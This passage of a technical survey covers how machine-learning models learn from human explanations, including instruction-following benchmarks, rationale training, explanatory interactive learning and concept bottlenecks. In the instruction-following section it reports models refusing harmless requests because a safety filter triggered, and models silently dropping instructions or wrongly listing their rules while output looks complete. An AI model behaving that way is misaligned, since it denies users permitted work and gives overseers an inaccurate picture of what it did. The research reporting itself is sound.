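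*Teach me how to Label* (2021) uses a language model to write labelling functions. It points out that most systems of this kind depend on a semantic parser, and that an accurate parser would let people phrase their explanations more loosely. NExT, a related system, allows inexact matches, so a function made from "her husband" can also apply to similar phrases. This lets an explanation cover more phrases once it has become a function, but does not help when the parser cannot turn the explanation into a function.

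ExpBERT gives the explanation to a language model as text instead of parsing it, so there are no parsing failures to list. Hancock and colleagues could count lost explanations because each explanation either produced a function or did not, and they could compare that function with the sentence. A neural network that takes the whole sentence as input may give a clause no weight without leaving any such trace.

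### Feedback that people give unprompted

BabbleLabble's annotators could see its grammar as they wrote. Stumpf, Sullivan and colleagues (2008), in *Integrating Rich User Feedback into Intelligent User Interfaces*, instead started from the feedback people chose to give. In an earlier study, the researchers had shown people a program that sorted email and explained its decisions with keywords. Most of the feedback adjusted the importance of keywords or proposed different ones. A learner that classifies by words can easily represent both kinds of change.

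A learner can take in feedback correctly and still not benefit from it. When Stumpf and colleagues turned users' feedback into constraints on a naive Bayes classifier, a simple method that treats each word as separate evidence, accuracy either fell or barely improved. In some cases the classifier already satisfied the constraints, so the feedback changed nothing. In others, the constraints left it too little freedom to fit the data.

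Their next program, E-mazing, used the feedback more aggressively. It scored unlabelled emails by the user's weighted keywords and added the ten it could file most confidently to the classifier's training data. The researchers analysed logs from 30 students, who had 40 minutes to work through 50 emails. Feedback improved accuracy, but the classifier's behaviour often fluctuated widely at first.

E-mazing marked emails in red when their predicted folder changed, and a panel described the likely benefits and risks of what the user had done. Even so, some of the user's emphasis was lost. The strongest vote for a keyword, "Increase a lot!!", set its weight to 2.0, and repeating the vote did not change it. Following every instruction would also have been unwise, because participants chose the same folder as the emails' original owners only 64.2 per cent of the time. A learner may have good reason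 to discount a teacher's input, but it can show the teacher when it does so.

*Interacting meaningfully with machine learning systems* (Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues, 2009) began with the kinds of feedback that users might give and then tried to incorporate some of them. In *Beyond Feature Relevance*, Gajos asked people to choose between pairs of digital cameras and explain their choices in their own words. Earlier systems had accepted only statements about which features were relevant, so they would have missed the other kinds of explanation people gave. People also combined features, set thresholds, stated general preferences, weighed one feature against another and imagined cameras that were not on offer. Some named features that the system had no field for, such as a touch screen, which appeared only in the written description.

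Gajos then added all these kinds of feedback to the training data. Combinations, thresholds, general preferences and imagined alternatives each improved the predictions modestly, but by more than statements about relevant features did. These were pilot results, but they suggest that the earlier systems could not accept some of the most useful feedback people gave. Users can see that a form with only a keyword slider has no place for a comment about a touch screen, whereas a text box accepts the comment whether or not the system uses it.

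### Instructions that language models leave out

Language models accept any sentence, and they can drop instructions that they are perfectly able to follow. Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, tested this with a benchmark called IFScale. They asked 20 models to write a business report containing between 10 and 500 specified words, with a separate instruction for each word. A program then counted the words that were missing altogether and, separately, those that appeared in an altered form, such as "accountable" for "accountability". The following approximate counts come from the published accuracy and error ratios for 500 instructions:

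| Model | Words included | Words omitted | Words altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 345 | 136 | 19 |
| o3 (high reasoning effort) | 314 | 160 | 26 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 264 | 203 | 33 |
| GPT-4.1 | 245 | 215 | 40 |
| GPT-4o | 77 | 395 | 28 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 34 | 453 | 13 |

With ten instructions, every model included at least 92 per cent of the required words. With 100, Gemini 2.5 Pro still included 98 per cent, but GPT-4o included only 49 per cent. GPT-4o's omissions are not a concept mismatch, because in *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) it succeeded 98 per cent of the time when its only instruction was to include certain keywords.

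IFScale does not record whether a report included a notice that words were missing. But for most models, the reports' coherence changed little as the list grew, so a reader who did not check the text against the list would see a normal business report.

The position of an instruction could also matter. Many models omitted or altered later instructions more often than earlier ones, and the difference was usually greatest in lists of around 150 to 200. GPT-4.1 mini, for example, made more than three times as many errors in the last third of a list of 100 as in the first third. A condition that a teacher adds at the end of a long list is therefore more likely to be omitted or altered.

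Newer models can handle much longer lists. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* describes a repeat of the test in May 2026, in which current models included all 500 words. Arize, which sells monitoring tools for AI systems, then extended the list until they failed:

- DeepSeek V4 Pro began to omit words at about 750 instructions and missed nearly half at 2,000.
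- Claude Opus 4.7 included only about half the words at 5,000. It also refused some requests outright, apparently because certain combinations of words triggered a safety filter.
- Gemini 3.1 Pro did very well up to 5,000, but beyond that it sometimes used up its output allowance on reasoning and wrote little or no report.
- GPT-5.5 included 99 per cent of the words at 5,000, despite a dip at 4,000. On very long lists it sometimes stopped and explained that it could not produce the full report.

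Users can see the failure when a model refuses or returns an empty page, but nothing warns them when a finished report is missing a thousand words. The exact thresholds are uncertain because Arize ran some models only a few times and has not yet published a formal paper.

Including a word is an easy instruction, and models fail with far fewer instructions when these are of different kinds. In *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026), as the number of instructions on maths problems rose from one to 20, the share followed fell from 96 to 59 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 94 to 21 per cent for GPT-5-mini. Some instructions in that benchmark conflict with each other, especially when one demands output in JSON, a rigid data format. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, avoided such conflicts by using independent rules for replacing words in a meaningless text. GPT-4o mini, an older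 and smaller model, could still follow only 37 or 38 of these rules at once at the required accuracy of 95 per cent.

Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, asked 15 models to write short texts under up to 12 constraints, such as the number of paragraphs or a banned letter. The best model, GPT-5.5, met all the constraints less than half the time when there were seven. Some failures were near misses rather than omissions, such as a text of 48 words when the target was 50, which shows that the model tried to meet it. Vasileva also set impossible tasks to see which of two conflicting constraints the models would give up. When the prompt banned the letter "e" but required the word "telephone", models always broke the ban and usually included the word. They obeyed other prohibitions much more reliably, and usually followed a ban on digits even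 when it prevented them from meeting another constraint.

A score that counts only perfect responses can make the problem look worse than it is. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, gave Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two Qwen models between 10 and 160 rules. With 80 rules, none of them produced a single response without a violation. But a model that followed each rule 95 per cent of the time, with independent errors, would break only four of the 80 rules on average and still produce a perfect response in fewer than one case in 50. A teacher who cares about one rule above all would also need to know which rules were broken.

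### Finding out what was dropped

A model may answer wrongly when asked which instructions it is following. *StateWise* (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, in conversations where the user added and withdrew rules. The model followed 89 per cent of the active rules in its first reply and 65 per cent in its eighth. When told to write out the current rules before each answer, it left out some and invented others. Its list was correct only 0.3 per cent of the time, and it followed fewer of the active rules than it did without the list. A teacher who relies on a wrong list is worse off than one with no list, though larger models may keep better lists.

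A second model is also an unreliable check. In an experiment by Harada and colleagues that Kutomanov summarises, models received ten instructions at once. A language model judge put their success rate at 66 per cent, but a program that tested each instruction put it at 21 per cent. The program was reliable because the instructions could be checked mechanically, like the words in IFScale. Checking "Don't spill coffee on my laptop" would need a program that can recognise the laptop and tell when coffee might reach it, which the two-feature robot could not do.

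## Human rationales as training data

A neural network can train directly on a teacher's reasons, without first turning them into programs the way BabbleLabble does. A rationale is the teacher's reason for a particular label. She can give it by highlighting the words that decided the label or by writing a sentence of explanation.

### Pointing and stating

*Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) discusses a pair of sentences from E-SNLI, a dataset in which annotators judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the first sentence a man "sits on a couch beside a colorful cushion", and in the second he "is laying down on the couch". The annotator highlighted "sits" and "laying".

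The highlight shows that the cushion is irrelevant, but not why the two highlighted words matter. The annotator presumably meant that nobody can sit and lie down at the same time, but the highlight also fits the rules "two sentences contradict each other if their verbs differ" and "any second sentence containing 'laying' is false". A learner that picked the first of these rules would wrongly find a contradiction between "sits on a couch" and "relaxes on a couch". A written reason would have excluded both rules, provided that the learner could represent postures and connect the words with them. A highlight is easier for a learner to use because every word of the text is already one of its features, but for the same reason a highlight cannot supply a concept that the learner lacks.

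A trained model needed more than the words "sits" and "laying" to keep its original answer. Deleting those two words lowered the probability of that answer by 0.999, and deleting everything else lowered it by 0.998. The researchers attribute the second drop to the model's failure to learn the rule that connects the words, but a text of two isolated words is also unlike anything in the model's training data.

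Some reasons do not correspond to any words an annotator could highlight. *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?* (Hase and Bansal, 2021) gives another pair from E-SNLI as an example. The first sentence describes a baby deciding that a guitar looks fun, and the second is "A blonde baby." The annotator's explanation was "Not all babies are blonde." She could have highlighted "blonde", but her reason was that the first sentence does not mention hair.

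### Targets, masks and added text

The simplest way to train on highlights is to make them an extra prediction target. The model predicts the label and, for each word, the probability that the teacher highlighted it. Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021), in *What to Learn, and How*, write the loss, the quantity that training tries to minimise, as

loss = ℓ(y, ŷ) + (λ/L) Σ ℓ(αᵢ, α̂ᵢ)

Here y is the correct label and ŷ is the model's prediction. For each of the L words, αᵢ is 1 if the teacher highlighted the word and 0 otherwise, and α̂ᵢ is the model's estimate of αᵢ. The loss ℓ is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct answer, and λ sets the weight of the highlights relative to the label.

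The example of the man on the couch is 24 words long. With λ at 1, a model that gives "laying" a probability of 0.1 instead of 0.9 adds about 0.09 to its loss. Giving "cushion" 0.9 instead of 0.1 adds the same amount. But a reader needs to see "laying" to spot the contradiction, and loses nothing by also seeing "cushion".

Highlights can also serve as a mask on the input. One network predicts which words matter, and a second predicts the label from those words alone. The loss above can train both together, so that the label has to depend on the selected words. A softer version gives some sentences more weight without hiding the rest. Strout, Zhang and Mooney (2019) used this version in *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?* to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Accuracy was 88.5 per cent when the model learned the weights by itself and 90 per cent when it learned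 them from human highlights. The difference is three of the 200 test reviews, and both figures come from the best of several runs. The highlights had a clearer effect on the sentences the model showed users as explanations. Judges preferred the sentences picked by the model trained on highlights for 43 per cent of reviews, preferred the other model's sentences for 20 per cent, and rated the rest equal.

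Developers can add a teacher's written reason to the model's input alongside the case. New cases come without reasons, so the system has to retrieve reasons that teachers gave for earlier cases or write its own. Giving it the teacher's reason for the case it is classifying can reveal the answer, and even highlighted words can do so. In the E-SNLI dataset, annotators followed different instructions for each label. They highlighted nearly 40 per cent of the words when the second sentence followed from the first but only about 16 per cent when the pair was neutral, so a model could learn to predict the label by counting highlighted words instead of reading them.

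Hase and Bansal also describe methods that use explanations to restrict which models training can produce. These include programs, such as BabbleLabble's labelling functions, and penalties on a model's own explanations. They found no earlier work in which training a text model to write explanations as an extra target had improved its accuracy. Lampinen and colleagues' agents did benefit from predicting explanations, perhaps because they learned distinctions that a language model picks up during pretraining.

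### When highlights are enough for a model

If a model answers better from the highlighted words than from the full text, the highlights contain something worth learning. In 2020, Carton and colleagues tested this on six datasets with the language model RoBERTa. They compared its accuracy on full texts and on highlights alone, both before and after retraining it on highlights.

In four of the six datasets, at least one of the two highlight-only versions beat the full text. By this measure, the human highlights were good for checking claims against Wikipedia (FEVER), answering questions about short passages (MultiRC) and judging long film reviews. They were mixed for E-SNLI and poor for judging single sentences from film reviews and spotting personal attacks in Wikipedia comments.

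Annotators sometimes left out information the model needed. One annotator, checking the claim that the album *No Way Out* was released in 1997, highlighted the release date but not the album's title. Another highlighted one insult in a comment and missed a second, so deleting the highlighted words barely changed the model's prediction. Annotators highlighted nothing in comments that contained no attack.

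The results also depended on the model. In five of the six datasets, RoBERTa's confidence in its original answer fell more than that of simpler classifiers, such as logistic regression, when the models were given only the highlighted words. RoBERTa was the most accurate model tested and probably made more use of the surrounding words. Highlights that are sufficient for one learner may therefore be insufficient for another, as we would expect if highlights rely on knowledge that the learner may not share with the annotator.

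### Better highlights without better answers

Carton and colleagues had previously tested highlights. In 2021, they trained on them, fine-tuning BERT, a 2018 language model, on three of these datasets.

| Accuracy in per cent | MultiRC | FEVER | E-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT without rationales | 68.1 | 90.2 | 89.7 |
| Mask learned without human highlights | 67.2 | 88.3 | 88.9 |
| Mask learned from human highlights | 67.0 | 90.7 | 87.8 |
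| Best modified version | 71.2 | 91.5 | 90.1 |

On MultiRC, training on human highlights raised the model's F1 for predicting highlights from 22.2 to 46.5, but its label accuracy fell slightly, from 67.2 to 67.0. On E-SNLI, the model also predicted highlights better and labels worse. Learning to predict the teacher's highlights was evidently a different task from learning to predict her labels.

To find the reason, the researchers corrupted the human highlights on MultiRC. BERT reached 74 per cent accuracy when it saw only the highlighted sentences, about six points more than with the whole passage. This advantage disappeared when they deleted roughly 40 per cent of the highlighted words, but adding an equal number of irrelevant words did much less harm. They therefore changed the training to tolerate extra words. They raised the penalty for missing a highlighted word, selected whole sentences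 instead of single words, and marked words as important or unimportant without hiding any.

The best version for MultiRC used all three changes and gained three points over plain BERT. It found 78 per cent of the highlighted words, compared with 53 per cent for the ordinary mask. The gain on FEVER was 1.3 points, and the gain of 0.4 on E-SNLI was not statistically significant. The best version for each dataset was selected from many (72 for MultiRC and FEVER, 36 for E-SNLI), which may slightly inflate the results. These models also had access to the full text, so they did not necessarily base their answers on the words they had marked.

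A model can select the relevant evidence and still answer incorrectly. In one FEVER example, the claim was that Legendary Entertainment is a subsidiary of Warner Bros. The annotator's highlight left out the sentence that names Legendary's actual owner, the Chinese conglomerate Wanda Group. The best model selected that sentence but still answered that the text supported the claim.

Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych (2020), in *Why do you think that?*, found the same gap with a model that selects one or two sentences and bases its answer on them. On MultiRC, training the two-sentence version on human rationales raised its F1 for selecting the right sentences from 27.5 to 51.4, but its accuracy stayed at 67.7 per cent. Every MultiRC question is supposed to require at least two sentences, yet a version that used only one was right 69.1 per cent of the time, compared with 57.2 per cent for always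 giving the most common answer. Many correct answers therefore didn't depend on all the evidence people had marked as necessary, and a model that can answer without that evidence gains little from it.

### When the reason refers to something hidden

With real text, researchers cannot easily tell what a model could have learned on its own. Hase and Bansal built an artificial task to control this. Each case is a row of 20 whole numbers, and the label depends on whether one number occurs more often than another. The first number in the row, the index, determines which two numbers to compare, according to a table that the model is not given.

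For example, a row might start with 962 and then 1. The explanation for index 962 lists the numbers 80, 40, 17 and 27. The 1 means that the label depends on the first pair, so it is "yes" if the row has more 80s than 40s. A 2 would mean comparing 17s with 27s. The model could memorise the numbers for every index from labelled examples, but this is difficult with 500 indexes and ten examples of each.

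The system retrieves explanations of earlier cases and adds them to the input as text, and RoBERTa then predicts the label. It never retrieves the explanation of the case being classified. During training, it learns both to retrieve and to classify.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 5,000 cases, no explanations | about 62% |
| 50,000 cases, no explanations | 87% |
| 5,000 cases with retrieved explanations | over 98% |
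| The same, with the index deleted from each row | 55% |
| 5,000 cases, each with only the two numbers to compare | about 75% |

Explanations helped more here than a tenfold increase in labels. They stopped helping when the researchers reduced the number of indexes, because RoBERTa could then infer from the row which numbers to compare, and it performed as well as if it had been given that information. Explanations also didn't help without the index, which connects a new case to an old explanation.

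The most surprising result is in the last row of the table, where giving the model exactly the two numbers that determined the label helped it less than giving it a list of four from which it had to choose. A person would read "80, 40" at the end of the row as an instruction to count 80s and 40s, but the model treated them as two more numbers in the row. It probably learned to answer "yes" if either pair satisfied the comparison, which is right whenever the pairs agree and half the time when they don't, or 75 per cent overall. The model could represent the correct rule, since it learned it from the longer explanations. It failed to connect the added numbers with counting, so this was a failure of grounding rather than a missing concept. Hase and Bansal warn against assuming that a model interprets an explanation as its author would.

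Even the full explanations failed when the two pairs always agreed in training. In that case, the labels give a learner no reason to prefer one pair, so a teacher would hope that an explanation could help. Hase and Bansal conclude that explanations can resolve this ambiguity only if the model already knows how to interpret them, and they expect language models to acquire much of this ability before task-specific training.

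On real text the same method produced no significant gain. Hase and Bansal tested it with training sets of different sizes on E-SNLI and on TACRED and SemEval, two datasets about relations between people or things. The change in accuracy ranged from −0.35 to +0.63 points, whereas doubling the number of TACRED examples from 5,000 to 10,000 added 1.28 points without any explanations. E-SNLI provided over half a million explanations, but TACRED had only 169 and SemEval 203, and the margin of error on SemEval was more than two points. The evidence for a lack of gain is therefore much stronger for E-SNLI than for the other two.

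### Rationales written by language models

Since then, researchers have increasingly had language models write the rationales. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, trained LLaMA-2-7B, an open model from 2023, on 18 tasks with up to 20,000 examples each. GPT-3.5 wrote a rationale for every example, and the researchers kept only those that led to the correct answer. One copy of LLaMA was trained to write a rationale and then the answer, and another was trained to give only the answer.

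Accuracy fell on 11 of the 18 tasks, but it rose by more than 40 points on all four sets of maths problems, including 51 points on GSM8K, a collection of school problems. It fell by 9 points on QQP, where the task is to judge whether two questions mean the same thing, though the researchers reduced the drop to 5 points by tuning the training settings. It hardly changed on product reviews (CR).

Training on rationales improved calibration more often than accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right 80 per cent of the time when it is 80 per cent confident, and calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Rationales reduced this error on 12 of the 18 tasks. On the five tasks where it fell most, it averaged 0.51 for the model trained on answers alone and 0.06 for the one trained on rationales. Accuracy also rose on these five tasks, and improvements in calibration and accuracy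 were correlated across all 18.

To find out why the rationales had lowered accuracy, Zhu and colleagues replaced them in three tasks with meaningless markers of the same length. Accuracy returned to the level of training on answers alone, so neither the format nor the extra length had caused the drop. They did not run this control on the maths problems, where it would have helped show whether the gain came from the content of the rationales or from the extra computation steps.

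Of 100 reviewed cases that only the model trained on rationales got wrong, its reasoning was illogical in 57, missed the point in 18, and merely restated the question in 23. When asked to sort "What position did Willie Davis play in baseball?" by topic, the model wrote that the question was about a position and chose "entity", but the dataset labels such questions "human being". Here the model's boundary between the two categories differs from the dataset's, and writing a fluent sentence about the question does not change that boundary.

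Harder tasks tended to gain more from rationales. Zhu and colleagues measured difficulty by how badly the model did without rationales, and report a correlation of 0.93 between difficulty and gain. Part of that correlation is built in, because calculating the gain involves subtracting the same score. When they measured difficulty by the length of the reasons that the untrained LLaMA wrote, the correlation was 0.71, but they found none when they used the length of GPT-3.5's reasons.

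The teacher in this study was another language model, so the study shows little about concepts that people have and machines lack. Recent work with human rationales is no more encouraging. *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability of clinical text classification models?* (2025) examined models that read pathology reports and identify where a cancer began. Experts' rationales produced modest and inconsistent gains, and adding more reports worked better. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) reviews other attempts and finds mixed results. Models improved at judging whether one sentence follows from another, but using readers' eye movements to help models work out what a pronoun refers to mostly brought no improvement.

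Current models can also use a teacher's reasons given in the prompt, without being trained on them. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) removed detailed rules and borderline cases from prompts that asked models to classify speakers from text. Gemini 2.5 Flash then did markedly worse on five of nine labels. But three models did slightly better on the label "serious" without the rules, which may have been ambiguous or too restrictive.

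### Why the gains are often small

A poor loss function is the best-supported explanation for why learning from human highlights didn't help BERT on MultiRC. The highlights raised its score by six points when it received them directly, but had no effect when it had to learn them with the ordinary loss. The modified training recovered about half of the six points without new annotation.

On FEVER, a model that received the human highlights reached 91.6 per cent and the best trained model reached 91.5, so there was little left to gain. Hase and Bansal's task shows one way this can happen, since explanations added nothing once the model could infer the hidden rule. But a model can also reach the right label through a shortcut, as many of the correct answers in Glockner and colleagues' study suggest, and so appear to have a concept that it lacks.

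Some annotations are noisy. About a quarter of the MultiRC highlights led BERT to the wrong answer, though it had already been wrong on most of those questions. Yet ignoring such highlights during training did not help, perhaps because this left fewer to learn from. The pathology models' gains also remained inconsistent when the researchers used only rationales sufficient for the right answer.

A missing concept is the hardest cause to establish, because these studies of real text did not first check whether the model had the concept behind the rationale. An experiment could separate the four causes by changing one thing at a time and testing the model on new sentence pairs about postures:

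| Possible cause | Change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The model already had the concept | Replace "sit" and "lie" with invented words for postures that exclude each other | Rationales help with the invented words but not the familiar ones |
| Noisy annotation | Ask several people to redo the highlights and settle their differences | The new highlights help under the old loss |
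| Poor loss | Give the model the correct highlights at test time | Accuracy rises, but not when the model has to predict the highlights itself |
| Missing concept | State the missing fact in terms the model already uses | Highlights begin to help only after this |

The third result could also mean that the network is too weak to find the right words, so the researchers would have to try several losses on the same network. They would need a group trained on randomly placed highlights of the same length, in case the number of highlighted words reveals the label. Another group should receive as many extra labelled pairs as annotators could produce in the time it takes to write the rationales. In that comparison on the pathology reports, extra labels helped more than rationales.

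## Correcting a model's reasons instead of its answers

A teacher who highlights the reasons for her labels does so before she knows what the model will get wrong. In explanatory interactive learning, she first sees the model's prediction and the reason for it, and corrects whichever is wrong. Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, introduced the approach with a program called CAIPI, which works in a loop:

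1. The program picks an unlabelled example, usually one the model is unsure about.
2. The model predicts a label, and an explanation tool marks the parts of the example that influenced the prediction most.
3. The teacher checks the label and the marked parts, and corrects them if necessary.
4. The program turns her corrections into training data, retrains the model and picks another example.

The explanation tool, LIME, makes variants of the example with some words or image regions missing, records the model's prediction for each variant, and fits a weighted sum to those predictions. The parts with the largest weights become the explanation.

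In CAIPI, the teacher does nothing if the label and the explanation are both right. If the label is wrong, she supplies the correct one but gives no feedback on the explanation. If the label is right but the explanation is wrong, she marks the parts that the model should not have used. Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020) give an example of this last case in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*. Their image classifier recognised horses by a source tag in the corner of the photographs. A teacher who could only confirm the label "horse" could not have objected to the tag.

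### Turning a correction into new examples

CAIPI makes several copies of the example for each part the teacher marked. Each copy keeps the label, but CAIPI replaces the marked part with random or alternative content, so the part no longer helps to predict the label. If she marks two parts and CAIPI makes three copies for each, the model gets six new examples.

To see why this works, suppose a linear classifier scores photographs by w₁ × (horse shape) + w₂ × (source tag) + b. Two copies of a photograph, one with the tag and one without, are both labeled "horse". If both lie exactly on the classifier's margin, the lowest score it accepts for a training example of a horse, their scores are equal. Since the tag adds w₂ to the score, w₂ must be zero.

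Teso and Kersting tested the method on small pictures of clothing. They added a patch to a corner of each picture. The patch's shade depended on the label in the training set but was random in the test set. A neural network trained on these pictures got 48 per cent of the test set right. Adding one copy of each training picture with a randomised patch raised this to 82 per cent, and adding three copies raised it to 85 per cent.

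They also built a task in which labels could not identify the intended rule. Grids of coloured pixels could be classified by whether the four corners had the same colour or by whether the three middle pixels in the top row had different colours, and every training grid met both conditions or neither. One linear classifier could represent both rules but hardly responded to corrections, because it tended to spread its weights over many features and could use both rules at once. A second classifier, which favoured rules with few features, shifted towards whichever rule the corrections supported. A correction may therefore fail even when the learner can represent what the teacher means. These tests used a simulated teacher who marked every irrelevant part and made no mistakes.

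### The "right for the right reasons" loss

Developers can also put the correction directly into the loss. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, penalise a model for being sensitive to parts of the input that the teacher has ruled out:

L = −Σ y_nk log ŷ_nk + λ₁ Σ (A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σ_k log ŷ_nk)² + λ₂ Σ θ_i²

The first term is the usual penalty for wrong answers. In it, y_nk is 1 if k is the correct class for example n and 0 otherwise, and ŷ_nk is the probability the model gives that class. The third term discourages large values of the model's parameters θ.

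The second term contains the teacher's correction. A_nd is 1 if she has ruled out part d (such as a pixel) of example n, and 0 otherwise. The derivative measures how much the model's log probabilities change when that part changes slightly. Suppose a simple two-class model gives "horse" a probability of 0.9 and puts a weight of 2 on the brightness of the source tag. The derivative is (1 − 2 × 0.9) × 2 = −1.6, and the tag adds its square, 2.56, to the sum. With a weight of 1 at the same probability, the tag adds only 0.64. Parts that the teacher has not ruled out add nothing, however strongly the model relies on them. λ₁ sets the strength of the correction, and the usual advice is to choose it so that the first two terms are of similar size.

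On the clothing pictures, this loss reached 85 per cent, the same as three copies per picture. It requires a differentiable model, whereas CAIPI's copies work with any classifier. The derivative also describes the model's behaviour only near one example. *Right for Better Reasons* criticises input gradients for only approximating the decision boundary. It instead constrains influence functions, which estimate how training examples affect a prediction.

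### Diseased leaves and the gel beneath them

Schramowski and colleagues applied the loss to plant disease. They cut discs from sugar beet leaves, some infected with the fungus *Cercospora beticola*, and laid them on agar, a nutrient gel. They took ordinary colour images and hyperspectral images, which record many wavelengths, and trained networks to tell healthy leaves from infected ones.

The hyperspectral network was right 99 per cent of the time, which made the researchers suspicious because the task is difficult. Its explanations showed that it recognised infected samples by the gel, even when the leaf had visible spots. The gel reflected light differently under infected leaves, so it was a reliable clue in this laboratory but would not be one in a field.

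A plant biologist reviewed the explanations and decided that the background was never a valid reason. The researchers simulated her corrections with masks that separated the leaf from its background. They applied the penalty to a late layer of the network rather than to the pixels. They also weighted the classes differently because infected samples were more common.

| Test images | Accuracy before correction | Accuracy after correction |
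|---|---|---|
| Ordinary colour | 89% | 87% |
| Hyperspectral | 99% | 95% |
| Hyperspectral, background replaced by the average background | 81% | 87% |
| Hyperspectral, background replaced by the average of the whole image | 50% | 82% |

The researchers had no test set without the misleading gel, so they made one by replacing the background. On the harsher version of this test set, the uncorrected network did no better than chance. The corrected network scored four points lower than the uncorrected one on the original images but 32 points higher on the harsher version, and its explanations now pointed to the spots on the leaves.

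The network for ordinary colour images still used the background to some extent with every setting the researchers tried. The corrected hyperspectral network relied mainly on wavelengths that colour images do not contain. The biologist could mark the gel as irrelevant for both networks, but this correction could not give the colour-image network the measurements that made the leaf informative.

### When the right region contains the wrong reason

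Suppose a robot has learned to keep coffee away from silver objects because its owner's laptop is silver. A heat map of its reasons would highlight the laptop, and the owner would approve. If she bought a black laptop, the robot would carry coffee over it. She could not prevent this by marking a region to ignore, because the colour and the laptop occupy the same pixels in the image.

*Right for the Right Concept* (Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting, 2020) demonstrates this with a training set of handwritten digits in which each numeral has its own colour. A simple network classified all the training digits correctly but only 23 per cent of the test digits, which had different colours. When it mistook a zero in the nines' colour for a nine, the heat map correctly highlighted the zero. A teacher who knew that colour was to blame could recolour the training digits, but she could not learn this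 from the heat map.

The researchers then created CLEVR-Hans3, a set of computer-generated scenes in three classes. Scenes in the first class contain a large cube and a large cylinder, and the cube is always grey in training but has a random colour in the test. Scenes in the second class contain a small metal cube and a small sphere, and the sphere is always metal in training but sometimes rubber in the test. The third class has no misleading property.

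Their alternative to pixel correction has two modules. The first turns an image into a table with a row for each object and columns for properties such as shape, size, material and colour. The second predicts the class from the table, and the explanation shows which cells mattered. A teacher can then rule out a cell or a whole column, so the model can use a correction such as "not because of its colour". In the main experiment, simulated feedback gave the pixel-corrected models the outlines of the relevant objects and the table-based models the true class rules.

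| Model | Test accuracy, CLEVR-Hans3 | Test accuracy, CLEVR-Hans7 |
|---|---|---|
| Image network, uncorrected | 70.3% | 84.5% |
| Image network, corrected regions | 70.8% | 89.3% |
| Concept table, uncorrected | 81.7% | 91.0% |
| Concept table, corrected concepts | 91.3% | 95.0% |

Correcting the regions made the image network's heat maps highlight the right objects but hardly changed its accuracy on CLEVR-Hans3. It helped more on CLEVR-Hans7, a version with seven classes, so region corrections can help when the confusion is partly about where to look. The concept table also had an advantage before any correction, because its first module had already learned the objects' properties from labelled scenes. The model had therefore been taught "colour" and "material" before the teacher needed those words.

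A single correction can apply to every image, so a teacher doesn't have to mark thousands of them. When Stammer and colleagues told the model never to use the colour grey, its accuracy on the first class rose from 53.0 to 83.5 per cent, but its overall accuracy rose only from 81.7 to 83.3 per cent. Because the three classes count equally, accuracy on the other two must have fallen from about 96 to 83 per cent on average. The margins of error are wide, but a teacher who looked only at the corrected class would have overestimated the benefit.

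### Concept bottlenecks and part-prototypes

One part of a concept bottleneck model predicts concepts that people have named, and another computes the label from those concepts alone. A teacher can correct the value of a concept ("that is a cube") or its influence on the label ("colour should not count"). Gupta and Narayanan (2024), in *A survey on Concept-Based Approaches for Model Improvement*, note that researchers have since found ways to add a concept layer to a network after training.

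Part-prototype networks learn typical image parts from the training set, without needing a list of names, and classify a new image by how closely its parts resemble them. A network might recognise a horse because one region resembles a stored picture of a mane and another resembles a stored source tag. In the debugging method of Bontempelli and colleagues, which Gupta and Narayanan summarise, a person tells the network which stored parts to use and which to avoid, and the network learns from this advice. If the person rejects the source tag once, the rejection applies to every photograph that contains a similar tag.

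A stored part is still a picture, so it can be as ambiguous as a heat map. If the part shows a grey cube, the teacher cannot tell whether the network compares new images with the cube's colour, its shape or both. People cannot always interpret these parts, so Bontempelli and colleagues let them supply additional concepts as supervision.

### What the explanation leaves out

A teacher can correct only the reasons she sees. If the table of objects had no column for material, she could not object to the model's use of metal spheres, even if the first module had somehow passed that information on. In *No Explainability without Accountability*, Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues (2020) measured how much an explanation can leave out. Their program sorted emails and highlighted the three words that mattered most to each prediction. When people named the three words they thought most useful, 77 per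 cent of their words were not among the highlighted ones. They could type any word, but a form that only let them accept or reject the highlighted words would have excluded most of their suggestions.

Explanations can also attribute a prediction to a concept that the model does not use. One common method gives a model examples of a concept, such as "red", and finds the direction in its internal activations that best separates them from other examples. It then measures whether moving in that direction would change the prediction. Gupta and Narayanan describe a case in which vertical lines are always red and horizontal ones always green. A model that has learned to recognise only the orientation of lines will still appear to use colour. If the teacher corrects it for using colour, she may damage a correct rule.

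Some of these problems have practical remedies. A developer can change one concept at a time, for example by recolouring the lines, and check whether the prediction changes. Schramowski and colleagues grouped the explanations of all their test images and found that the network used one strategy for healthy leaves and another for infected ones. A teacher who saw only a few images might have missed this pattern. Letting people add concepts, as Bontempelli and colleagues do, helps when the teacher knows what is missing. None of these methods guarantees that the explanation includes every reason. Schramowski and colleagues acknowledge that their approach assumes both the explanations and the feedback are faithful.

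### Leakage through the concept layer

Even with a complete list of concepts, the concept scores can carry information that the concept names do not describe, which is called leakage. Suppose a concept layer gives "large cube" a score of 0.95 when the cube is grey and 0.75 when it is any other colour. The teacher sees "yes" for "large cube" in both cases. The second part of the network can set its threshold at 0.85 and put only scenes with large grey cubes in the first class, so it uses colour even though the teacher has deleted the colour column. Training can encourage this if the two parts learn together, because a score that reveals the colour helps the network predict the training labels.

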